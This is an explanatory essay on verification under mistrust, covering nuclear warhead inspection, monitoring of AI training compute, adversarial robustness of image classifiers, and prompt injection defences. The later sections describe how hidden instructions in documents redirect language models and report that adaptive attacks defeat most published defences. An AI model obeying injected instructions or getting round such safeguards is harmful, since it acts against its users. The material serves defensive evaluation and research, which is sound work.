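It is hard to be sure that the reference warhead is real. Kowitt and colleagues suggest relying on where it came from. The monitor might take it from a deployed missile chosen at random, since a country is unlikely to fill its missiles with fakes. Both sides then have to guard the reference, and they need one for each type of warhead. If the host substitutes a fake reference, every fake that matches it will pass inspection.

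### What the monitor gives up

A monitor who sees a red light cannot tell whether the object is fake or the detector is faulty. A scientist who gets a strange result would normally look at the spectrum. Temperature changes, for example, stretch or squeeze the whole graph from a sodium iodide detector, and an expert could recognise that pattern. The monitor sees only the light, so an ordinary fault could lead to an accusation of cheating.

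Kowitt and colleagues ran into a fault of this kind when an unstable neutron source made the count rates in their experiment vary by more than 15% in a single day. A digital recorder running alongside let them correct the affected measurements, though the recorder would be disconnected during a real inspection. They left those measurements out of their main result.

Showing inspectors only a green light also hides information they could use. If a host removed a tenth of the plutonium from each warhead, an attribute test with a low threshold would still pass every warhead, but a full spectrum might show the change.

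### Who supplies the equipment

As with a seismic station, the monitor has to authenticate the equipment in case the host has rigged the green light to come on every time, and the host has to certify it in case the monitor has built it to leak secrets.

Under New START, the recently expired nuclear treaty, these two processes interfered with each other. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. According to Vavrek and colleagues, the host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and kept it in storage between uses. This reassured the host but gave it opportunities to tamper. The inspectors' main protection was to check that the detector responded to a known radioactive source. This limited protection was tolerable because the treaty permitted only simple neutron counters, used mainly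 to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. An instrument used to verify warheads would need much stricter checks.

Designers therefore prefer simple hardware to capable hardware. A modern chip has millions of parts, each too small to show up in X-ray images, so neither side can prove that the chip contains nothing extra. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose larger parts are easier to inspect. Kowitt and colleagues went further and built an instrument with no digital chips or software. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal that might contain secrets. Inspectors could X-ray the parts or take samples apart.

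The instrument sends pulses of neutrons through the object towards a detector about two metres away. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and neutrons of different energies take different times to arrive. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in two agreed periods. One, 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, covers an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly. The other, 95 to 105 microseconds after the pulse, covers energies it does not absorb strongly. The result is the first count divided by the second, so a host cannot pass the test with a material that blocks all neutrons.

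The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Chance would produce a difference this large about once in a billion tests. But these were flat plates at opposite extremes of enrichment. A real warhead has a complicated shape, and a careful cheat would use a closer imitation. The team did not test plutonium or fakes with the wrong shape.

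The simple design makes the instrument less flexible and slower. Someone has to adjust the circuit physically to look at a different isotope, whereas a digital instrument would need only new settings. Measuring how absorption varies across a range of energies would make cheating harder, but the circuit can measure only one narrow period at a time. Each of these measurements took 40 minutes in a trial on tungsten.

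Someone could still rig simple parts in the factory or during shipping, so the two sides would again rely on taking apart randomly chosen units. In one proposal, the monitor supplies n copies of the instrument, the host takes apart all but two, and the inspection uses the remaining pair interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues give the chance of missing a malicious substitution as:

p = 2 / (n × (n − 1))

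The formula assumes that the monitor has rigged two copies of the instrument and needs both to survive. With ten copies, the chance that both survive is about 2.2%. But a single rigged copy would survive 20% of the time, and one may be enough to leak a secret. The host also has to destroy eight copies to use two.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier has to protect a secret it has already measured, whereas a zero-knowledge comparison avoids recording the secret. The term "zero-knowledge" comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

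Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version for warheads in 2014. The monitor fires neutrons through an object at an array of detectors. The pattern of neutrons that get through would normally form an image of the inside, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels the expected pattern. If 600 neutrons should reach one detector and 250 should reach another, the host loads the first with 400 and the second with 750. A genuine object then brings every detector to about 1,000, and the monitor learns only that the object matches.

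The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares several identical sets, and the monitor randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under inspection. A set loaded to suit the fake might end up behind the reference warhead and reveal the cheating.

Kowitt and colleagues instead hide the secret with a sheet of uranium, which the host places in the beam without revealing its thickness. Because the sheet also absorbs neutrons, the monitor cannot tell how much of the absorption is due to the warhead. The monitor can still compare the reference with the object as long as the sheet stays the same.

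These methods require less trust in electronics but more in the reference and the arrangement of the equipment. If the host could secretly swap the sheet for a thicker one, the extra uranium could make up for what was missing from a fake, so the monitor has to watch the sheet closely but may not measure it. In Glaser's scheme, an honest host also has to position the warhead accurately. If it is misaligned, the starting counts no longer cancel the pattern, and what remains could reveal part of the design.

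### The charge of security theatre

Roger Johnston and Jon Warner, who looked for weaknesses in security devices at Argonne National Laboratory, doubted that much of this equipment would stop a determined cheat. They warned in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that seals and information barriers could both become security theatre, Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to stop an attacker.

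They had studied many hundreds of seals and found that typical ones had serious design flaws and were easy to fake. The people who installed and inspected them almost always lacked the training to detect tampering reliably. They also considered a mechanical tamper switch about as good as no tamper detection.

Johnston and Warner's case against information barriers is weaker because they did not report breaking one. They used a checklist of 25 warning signs and judged that 17 of them (68%) applied to work on barriers, compared with 16 (64%) for seals and six (24%) for the rule that two people must be present during sensitive work. Several signs concern the people involved, such as whether developers are proud of the device or have little security experience. These may be good reasons to examine a device more closely, but they cannot show that it fails. Johnston and Warner did the scoring themselves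 and acknowledged that others might disagree.

Their most convincing argument does not depend on the checklist. A barrier has to work, keep the secret, and produce a result that inspectors can believe even though the host will probably build and operate it. They thought the first two problems could be solved but the third might not be. They recommended having sceptics attack a design early, while its developers can still change it.

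They also acknowledged that inspection theatre has uses, since even a weak inspection gets inspectors into the building, where they can talk to staff and notice things.

### Testing the whole instrument with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues have developed a test that could answer part of this criticism. They assume that the host can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without being caught, so they look for changes in how the instrument behaves. Their method, published in a journal in 2025, is called differential fuzz testing. Programmers use "fuzz" to mean random inputs that might expose a fault.

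The monitor first runs the untouched instrument through a secret series of random settings and records the results. The host then certifies the instrument, and the two sides carry out the inspection. Afterwards the monitor takes the instrument straight back and repeats the same series. If the host has changed the software or hardware, some of the results should differ.

Radioactive decay is random, so two honest spectra never match exactly. For each setting, the team compared the counts p and p′ in every channel before and after:

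χ²/ν = (1/J) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

J is the number of channels, here 1,024. The result is close to 1 if the spectra differ only by chance, and much higher if something has changed.

The team tried this with two attacks on a sodium iodide detector. Both altered a widely used software library, so checking the instrument's own code would not have revealed them.

- **An attack set by the clock.** The host removes 10% of a warhead's nuclear material, and the altered software adds 10% to the count between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection. The monitor's random settings included the instrument's clock, and about a third of the times fell within that hour. The tampered system set off the alarm in 38 of 100 measurements, and the untampered one in none.
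- **An attack set by the count.** The altered software adds or removes counts whenever the total differs from what a genuine warhead should give. Random detector settings also changed the total and so triggered the attack. The alarm went off in 70 of 100 measurements. The team had to double the alarm threshold from 2 to 4, probably because the detector had drifted, and the untampered system still appears to have given one false alarm.

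Each series of 100 measurements took at least 50 minutes, and the monitor has to run it twice. This is a fairly short time for a test that covers the software, settings and hardware together.

The results show that the method can find attacks that the test happens to trigger. The researchers used caesium-137 as their radioactive source, so they would have missed an attack that switched on only when it detected weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Testing with those materials is possible but harder to arrange. The researchers also wrote both attacks themselves, which made the test much easier than finding attacks designed by a state that has studied the method.

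Fuzz testing is also least useful for information barriers, which worried Johnston and Warner most. It works by comparing detailed outputs, and a barrier removes nearly all the detail. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be of limited use there. A monitor could test the detector before the host attaches the barrier, but would then need another way to check the barrier itself.

### Limits on AI training

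Governments may face a similar problem if they agree to limit AI training. Developers train their most capable models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, so several proposals would set a threshold for the computing used in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban runs above a strict threshold and have inspectors at monitored sites approve training before it begins.

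A data centre's operator can keep ordinary logs of which jobs ran on which chips. These logs help it find faults and bill customers, and a cooperative operator has little reason to falsify them. A rival state can't rely on them because the host could edit them. The host also wouldn't want to hand over complete logs, because they could reveal commercial and military work.

AI chips add a further difficulty because they have more than one use. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, notes that most chips that run finished AI models can also train new ones. Counting the chips in a building therefore does not show whether they are running models or training them.

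In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a deliberately difficult case. The United States and China agree that either country may carry out a training run above a certain size on the chips the agreement covers only if it declares the run in advance and lets the other side monitor it. The agreement provides warning without capping what either country can build. Daley assumes both countries want to avoid surprises. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

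To check a declaration, the monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how fast the host can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading company organises its research.

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The equipment and institutions must be able to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the host must be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they should not see does not meet this standard. An information barrier is an attempt to meet it for a warhead.

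Monitoring a data centre without exposing its secrets is harder because it would have to continue for years, whereas a warhead inspection can end after one answer. Even a series of simple reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the monitor combined them with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements. Better AI would help the monitor detect cheating, but it would also help the monitor infer such secrets, including from old data. The host might then release less information, which would leave the monitor less certain and probably lead it to demand more access.

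Daley wants designers to state what each mechanism can reveal, test it against repeated questions and combined data sources, and limit how long anyone keeps the results. He mentions work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He says that whether filterability is possible against a state "remains conjecture".

### Asking the chip to report on itself

Some recent AI chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. This feature, called attestation, is part of confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data private even from the machine's operator.

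*EnclaveX* (2026) measures the delay. On a system with an Nvidia H200 chip, the full attestation took about 1.18 seconds, which is about 15 milliseconds (around 1.3%) longer than the standard version. This is the time needed to produce and check a statement, so it does not show how much monitoring would slow a training run. The measurement also did not test whether a state with physical access to the chip could forge the statement.

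The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, thinks current confidential computing is good enough for checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale. For extremely sensitive work, it expects countries would have to invest heavily in security and new equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) nevertheless suggests that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a special data centre that both sides had verified.

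In more ambitious designs, a separate security processor would keep a signed count of each AI chip's calculations and wipe its own secrets if someone broke in. Other designs would slow or stop a chip whose licence had expired. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of these ideas, cites a description of remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven". It found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run cryptographically.

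More fundamentally, a rival has to trust whoever made the chip. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the trace impurities in its silicon. The layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

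### Watching the cables

Cankaya's working paper, which MIRI published in June 2026, proposes a retrofit that avoids the need for a chip both sides trust. It would work in four steps:

1. Devices on the cables leaving a group of AI chips copy the traffic and turn each batch into a hash, a short code that is practically certain to change if the data change. The monitor receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
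2. The monitor later picks some hashes at random. The host has to produce the matching data inside an isolated room in its own data centre.
3. Three sets of computers check the data and repeat the declared work. The host trusts one set, the monitor trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. If all three agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

The host can recalculate every hash to check that the monitor's devices are sending nothing else. It also retransmits the signals with its own equipment, so the monitor can't hide information in their timing. Only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two, have to satisfy both sides, and these parts, like the 500-part neutron counter, contain no logic that either side could rig.

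Repeating the work exactly is difficult because AI chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Without an exact match, the host could blame a discrepancy on rounding or hide information in the small differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also from MIRI, shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding.

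Checking a random sample keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya gives these results:

| Records checked | Chance of catching a host if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, which is a great advantage. A host that needs to stay hidden fails if the monitor catches it once. But the formula assumes that the monitor recognises every false record it examines and that the records cover everything the chips did. A mismatch could also come from a technical fault, so the two sides would need to agree on how to investigate one before making accusations.

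Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, since nobody has built the whole system. The design is easier to apply to running AI models than to training them, because a few hundred chips can run a model as a self-contained group with only modest traffic in and out. Training may spread across an entire data centre, so monitoring it would require treating the whole site as one group or tapping much faster internal links.

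The isolated room is another risk because the monitor's computers would handle the host's secret models there. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Other open questions include how to install and power the equipment securely, and how to stop the host from sending data out by radio or through the power lines.

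### Proving a calculation without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. The host would prove mathematically that a declared calculation produced a given result, and the monitor's computers would never handle the secret data.

Proving what a chip computed without revealing the model takes a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a test in which one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Without the proof, the chip could process that text in under a second. At 803 seconds each, 3,000 checks would keep one chip busy for about four weeks. A large data centre could easily spare a chip for this, but the most capable models are much bigger and the test did not cover training. Standard proofs also do not reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

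*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured six proof systems and found that generating proofs still takes a lot of resources. It cautions that studies often report how much new hardware speeds up one cryptographic operation, which does not show how much it would reduce the total resources needed.

### Chips outside the agreement

Even a perfect record of a declared data centre contains no information about undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The paper reports that the research group Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million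 leading AI chips to particular sites. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public information, so a government should be able to find more.

Hidden sites will become a bigger problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, because they could then use smaller buildings. The agreed threshold could also become a poor guide to what a model can do. Daley points out that some models gain new abilities by doing more calculation when they answer a question, without a new training run.

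Even with better equipment, governments will have to decide how much undetected training they can tolerate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

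## Training AI models to resist attack and counting what they lose

Even with limits on AI training, people could attack the models that developers still train. Anyone who can send a model a picture or a document can choose one that makes it fail, so developers try to harden the model itself.

Researchers can train the same AI model with and without protection and give both versions the same test. This makes the cost of hardening much easier to measure for a model than for a satellite like KENNEN, which nobody built in both hardened and ordinary versions. The protection is harder to measure, because a test can include only attacks that somebody has thought of.

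### Training on the worst case

The longest record of training models to resist attack comes from image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat". More than a decade ago, researchers found that they could make a classifier confidently give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on pictures altered to fool it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its goal like this:

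min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

- x is a picture and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for all the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.
- L is the loss, a score for how wrong the model's answer is.
- δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

"Max" means choosing, for each picture, the permitted change that does the most damage. The formula averages that damage over all the training pictures, and "min" means the developer adjusts θ to make the average as small as possible. Without the "max", the formula describes ordinary training.

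Δ, the set of changes the attacker may make, is a simple threat model. In the most common test, the attacker may raise or lower each colour value in each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The training covers only those changes, so an attacker who rotates the picture is outside the threat model.

Adversarial training is slow because the computer must search for the worst change to each picture before every adjustment to the model. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing. It may also need more data. Developers can meet both requirements once, before release, but a loss of accuracy lasts as long as people use the model.

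### Many weak clues and one strong one

Tsipras and colleagues devised a simple example in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. A model has to sort objects into two classes, +1 and −1. It has one strong clue, which equals the correct label 95% of the time.

It also has many weak clues, say 10,000. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.03 for class +1 and on −0.03 for class −1. A single weak clue has the correct sign only about 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the randomness. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely on the weak clues.

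If an attacker can change every clue by up to 0.06, they can push each weak clue that far towards the wrong class, which moves the centre of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The strong clue only moves from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

| | Nobody attacking | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model that averages the weak clues | 99.9% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Model that uses only the strong clue | 95% correct | 95% correct |

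The weak clues are real evidence, so a model that ignores them performs worse in normal operation. A robust model has to ignore them anyway because the attacker can reverse them all at once.

Compromising between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack does not help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this example, a model's accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A model that is 96% accurate in ordinary use can be at most 76% accurate under attack. Raising ordinary accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers this maximum from 95% to 19%. More training data would not change the limit, because it comes from the clues themselves.

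### Whether real pictures work this way

Two replies in 2020 argued that much of the loss in practice comes from how developers train models.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four standard collections of pictures. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference at any one point, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the closest two training pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart. The usual attack can move a picture by only 0.031, so an altered training picture is still at least 0.181 from every training picture in another class. In the other collections, the gap was also at least three times the largest change the usual attack can make, once they had set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

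If the classes are this far apart, assigning each picture to the nearest class gives the right answer both before and after an attack. No rule can do this in the example with the weak clues, because the two classes overlap.

The proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not how to train one. Constructing it requires knowing the full range of pictures that belong to each class, while a real model learns from a sample. Yang and colleagues found that robust models did much better on their training pictures than on new ones, and attributed a large part of the lost accuracy to this gap. Adding dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them, improved accuracy both with and without an attack.

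Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, addressed the shortage of labelled pictures, which are expensive because a person has to check each one. Unlabelled pictures are plentiful, so they had an ordinary model label extra ones and then trained the robust model on those too. They proved that this eliminates the trade-off in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. On CIFAR-10 it improved both ordinary and robust accuracy for every size of training set they tried. That comparison was with plain adversarial training, however, so it shows that the method can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy, but not that it eliminates it.

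More training data can either increase or reduce the ordinary accuracy lost to adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reported that the gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that with very few pictures, adversarial training could raise ordinary accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits, and that the loss appeared only as they added more. These findings can both be true if the gap first opens and later narrows, but a developer should measure it with the amount of data the real model will have.

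### What the best classifiers lose

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When another attack succeeds more often, RobustBench records the lower score. The table combines RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, with figures that Bunzel (2026) compiled in *VanillaBench* from the same leaderboard and other published results. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

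| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top robust model, nobody attacking | 93.7% | 75.2% | 78.8% |
| Top robust model, under attack | 73.7% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| Best ordinary model, nobody attacking | 99.5% | 96.1% | 91.0% |
| Average loss compared with the same network trained normally | 7.9 points | 14.0 points | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet test limits the attacker to changes half as large as those allowed in the other two tests, so the 62.1% does not mean that ImageNet is easier to defend than CIFAR-100.

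The size of the loss depends heavily on the comparison model. RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 model that scores 94.8% normally and 0% under attack. The leading robust model's normal accuracy is about one point below that model's, but nearly six points below the best ordinary model's. Bunzel complains that papers on robust models almost never give such a comparison, so a buyer can't tell whether protection lowers accuracy by two points or ten.

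The last row of the table is the closest to a fair test because it compares networks of the same design. But Bunzel found an exact match for only 81 of the 166 robust models in these three tests, and only ten of those 81 are for CIFAR-100. The row also includes models from as early as 2018, which were worse than today's. A service that labels a million pictures a day would make about 79,000 more mistakes a day if it lost 7.9 points of accuracy, even if nobody attacked it.

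Results since 2018 partly support the two replies. A well-known robust model from that year scored 87.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 44.0% under attack. The current leader scores more than six points higher on ordinary pictures and nearly thirty points higher under attack, so better methods and more data have improved both together. But its developers used 300 million synthetic pictures, compared with the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, and an attacker can still defeat it on about a quarter of pictures with changes that people would barely notice. No one has avoided the remaining loss or shown that it is unavoidable.

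### Ignoring a command without deleting it

Language models face a different problem, called prompt injection. When a user asks a model to translate a web page or summarise an email, the model receives the request together with the page or email. An attacker can hide instructions in that text to make the model act against its user.

Developers usually test a defence by counting how often the model follows the hidden instruction. That count misses a failure that can affect people who are not under attack. Suppose a factory asks a model to translate a machine's manual, which contains the sentence "Ignore the previous step if the red light is on." The model should translate this sentence like any other. A model trained to ignore commands in outside text may leave it out, and the translation will still read smoothly. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) points out that a general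 check of whether the output is useful can easily miss the omission.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a test that separates these outcomes. It has 1,168 items, divided fairly evenly between translating, editing, listing things in a document and counting them. Each item contains an inserted question. In one, the model has to list every university in a document that names two, and the inserted text asks which state Stanford University is in. There are three main outcomes:

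- The model answers "California", which means that it obeyed the inserted text.
- The model lists three universities, including Stanford, which means that it ignored the instruction but kept the text as part of the document.
- The model lists only the original two, which means that it effectively deleted the inserted text.

The last two would both count as successful defence in an ordinary security test, but only the model that lists three has done what the user asked.

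The researchers call the share of items in which the model does not obey its security, and the share in which it does not delete the text its fidelity. They tested 48 configurations, meaning combinations of a model, any added defence, and how much reasoning the model did before answering. These are some of the results, without extra reasoning:

| Model | Added defence | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
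| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 85.2% | 67.7% |

Meta publishes its Llama models for others to modify. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's request over answers that follow an injected one. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially optimised symbols to the model's input. No configuration scored near the top on both measures.

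SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure on the smaller Llama model, but they change how it handles inserted text in different ways. On the 574 items where the undefended model had obeyed the inserted text, the model with SecAlign treated the text as part of the document 54% of the time and deleted it 37% of the time. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 27% and 60%. Security scores alone would give a buyer no reason to prefer SecAlign, although it is much better for translation.

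### How to read the fidelity scores

The fidelity score measures only whether the model deleted the text, so a model that obeys an attack can still score high. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% but handled the inserted text as part of the document in only 57% of items. SecAlign raised that share to 70% because the model obeyed fewer attacks. If most of a company's documents contained attacks, SecAlign would improve its translations as well as its security.

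Most documents contain no attacks, though, and the loss matters most for them. The test estimates that loss only indirectly because every item has something inserted. The items closest to ordinary text contain a plain question with no attack phrases around it. Across all configurations, the models obeyed 12% of these questions and handled 73% correctly without obeying. A company that translates manuals would get a better estimate by running its own manuals through the model with and without the defence and looking for missing sentences.

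Hermon and colleagues also tested 252 tasks in which a model used tools, such as one that fetches messages. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never obeyed the attacker, but their fidelity ranged from 53% to 73%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 44% without SecAlign and 32% with it, so the defence accounts for about 12 points of the model's shortfall, and the rest was present without it.

Some protection reduced fidelity much less. Seven commercial models became more secure when they did more reasoning before answering. At the highest of three reasoning levels, security rose by an average of 12.6 points and fidelity fell by only 0.9. The main drawbacks for the user are longer waits and more computing.

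### Recovering the lost text

As with the image classifiers, part of the loss seems to come from the training method. SecAlign trains a model not to obey injected text but doesn't train it to keep that text. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further, using pairs of answers to the same item, to favor keeping the text over deleting it and deleting it over obeying it.

The researchers left all 273 editing items out of this training and used them as a test. Fidelity on those items rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security stayed at about 99%. The original Llama model, with no defence, scored 83.9% for fidelity, according to the project's web page, *SecFid* (2026). The extra training therefore recovered nearly all the fidelity lost to SecAlign on this task.

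This result comes from one small model, and the editing items used the same kind of inserted question as the training items, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the test. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with an earlier abstract of *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* on the conference's website, which said that defences "inevitably impair" a model's handling of harmless text that looks like instructions. The final paper describes a trade-off only in the models and defences it tested.

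Better training cannot settle every case, because the same sentence can be harmless in one document and an attack in another. Hermon and colleagues give a rule for these cases. Suppose there is a probability α that a passage is an attack. Deleting it is the better choice when:

α > cost of deleting harmless text / (cost of deleting harmless text + cost of obeying an attack)

A translation company might consider losing a genuine sentence nine times as bad as letting an attack spoil one translation. It should then delete a passage only if the chance that the passage is an attack is above 90%. For an agent that makes payments, obeying an attack might be 99 times as bad as losing a genuine sentence, so it should delete any passage with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A passage with a 20% chance of being an attack should therefore be translated, but should be deleted before it reaches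 the payment agent. No single setting suits both customers, so a developer who sells them the same model should make the defence adjustable.

The rule covers only two choices, keeping the passage or deleting it. A system could also keep the passage but prevent the model from acting on it, which requires protections outside the model.

### What the Defense Trilemma proves

Some developers leave the model as it is and put a wrapper in front of it, a program that rewrites suspicious prompts before the model reads them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

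1. It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
2. It preserves utility, which here means that it leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.
3. It is complete, so that the model's response to every rewritten prompt is safe.

The theorem also assumes the prompts form a connected space, with no gaps between them. Each prompt has a danger score that changes smoothly across this space, and some prompts are safe and others are not.

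To prove this, suppose that danger scores run from 0 to 1 and a prompt is safe if it scores below 0.5. The wrapper must leave all safe prompts unchanged, however close their scores are to 0.5. Because the wrapper can't make sudden jumps, it must also leave unchanged a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. That prompt isn't safe, so the wrapper is not complete.

On its own, this result is fairly harmless. It guarantees only one prompt exactly on the line, and if the developer has drawn the line cautiously, the response to that prompt may be no worse than a polite refusal. To prove that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues add the condition that, in some direction, the danger rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it.

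The smoothness assumption is also questionable because prompts consist of words, and no prompt is halfway between "cat" and "dog". The researchers reply that one can always draw a smooth surface through a finite set of test results, and that the theorem applies to that surface. But a point on the surface may not correspond to any prompt a person could type.

They also prove a version for a finite list of prompts, which needs no smoothness. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes all the others safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is not very worrying, since a wrapper could do it by replacing every attack with "Hello". But it means that a developer who wants a record of attacks has to save the prompts before the wrapper changes them.

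The main theorem no longer applies if any one of the three properties is dropped. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt scoring 0.5 or more is not continuous, and it would work perfectly if the scores were right. The researchers also mapped prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid and found 66 unsafe squares. When they simulated a wrapper that could make sudden, long jumps, none of those squares remained unsafe.

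The theorem therefore does not prove that prompt injection is unsolvable. Bhatt and colleagues say it does not cover training the model, changing its design, blocking prompts, checking its output or asking a person to review it. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, but that check does not show whether the assumptions fit a real product. A reviewer can still use the result to challenge a supplier who claims that a wrapper makes small, smooth changes, never affects a safe prompt and stops every attack.

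### Why published protection is often too good

Classifier researchers learned early to distrust reports of new defences. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced a leaderboard of defences, cites a large study in which AutoAttack exposed weaknesses that almost all the original tests had missed. Some defences on the leaderboard now score almost zero under attack. One is 93.8% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but only 0.3% accurate under attack, hardly better than having no defence.

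Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Some were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules.

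The original tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed themselves a large computing budget. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. These are some of the results from the automated attacks:

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
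|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the text the model should trust, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate filter to flag attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate filter to flag attacks | 71% |
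| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

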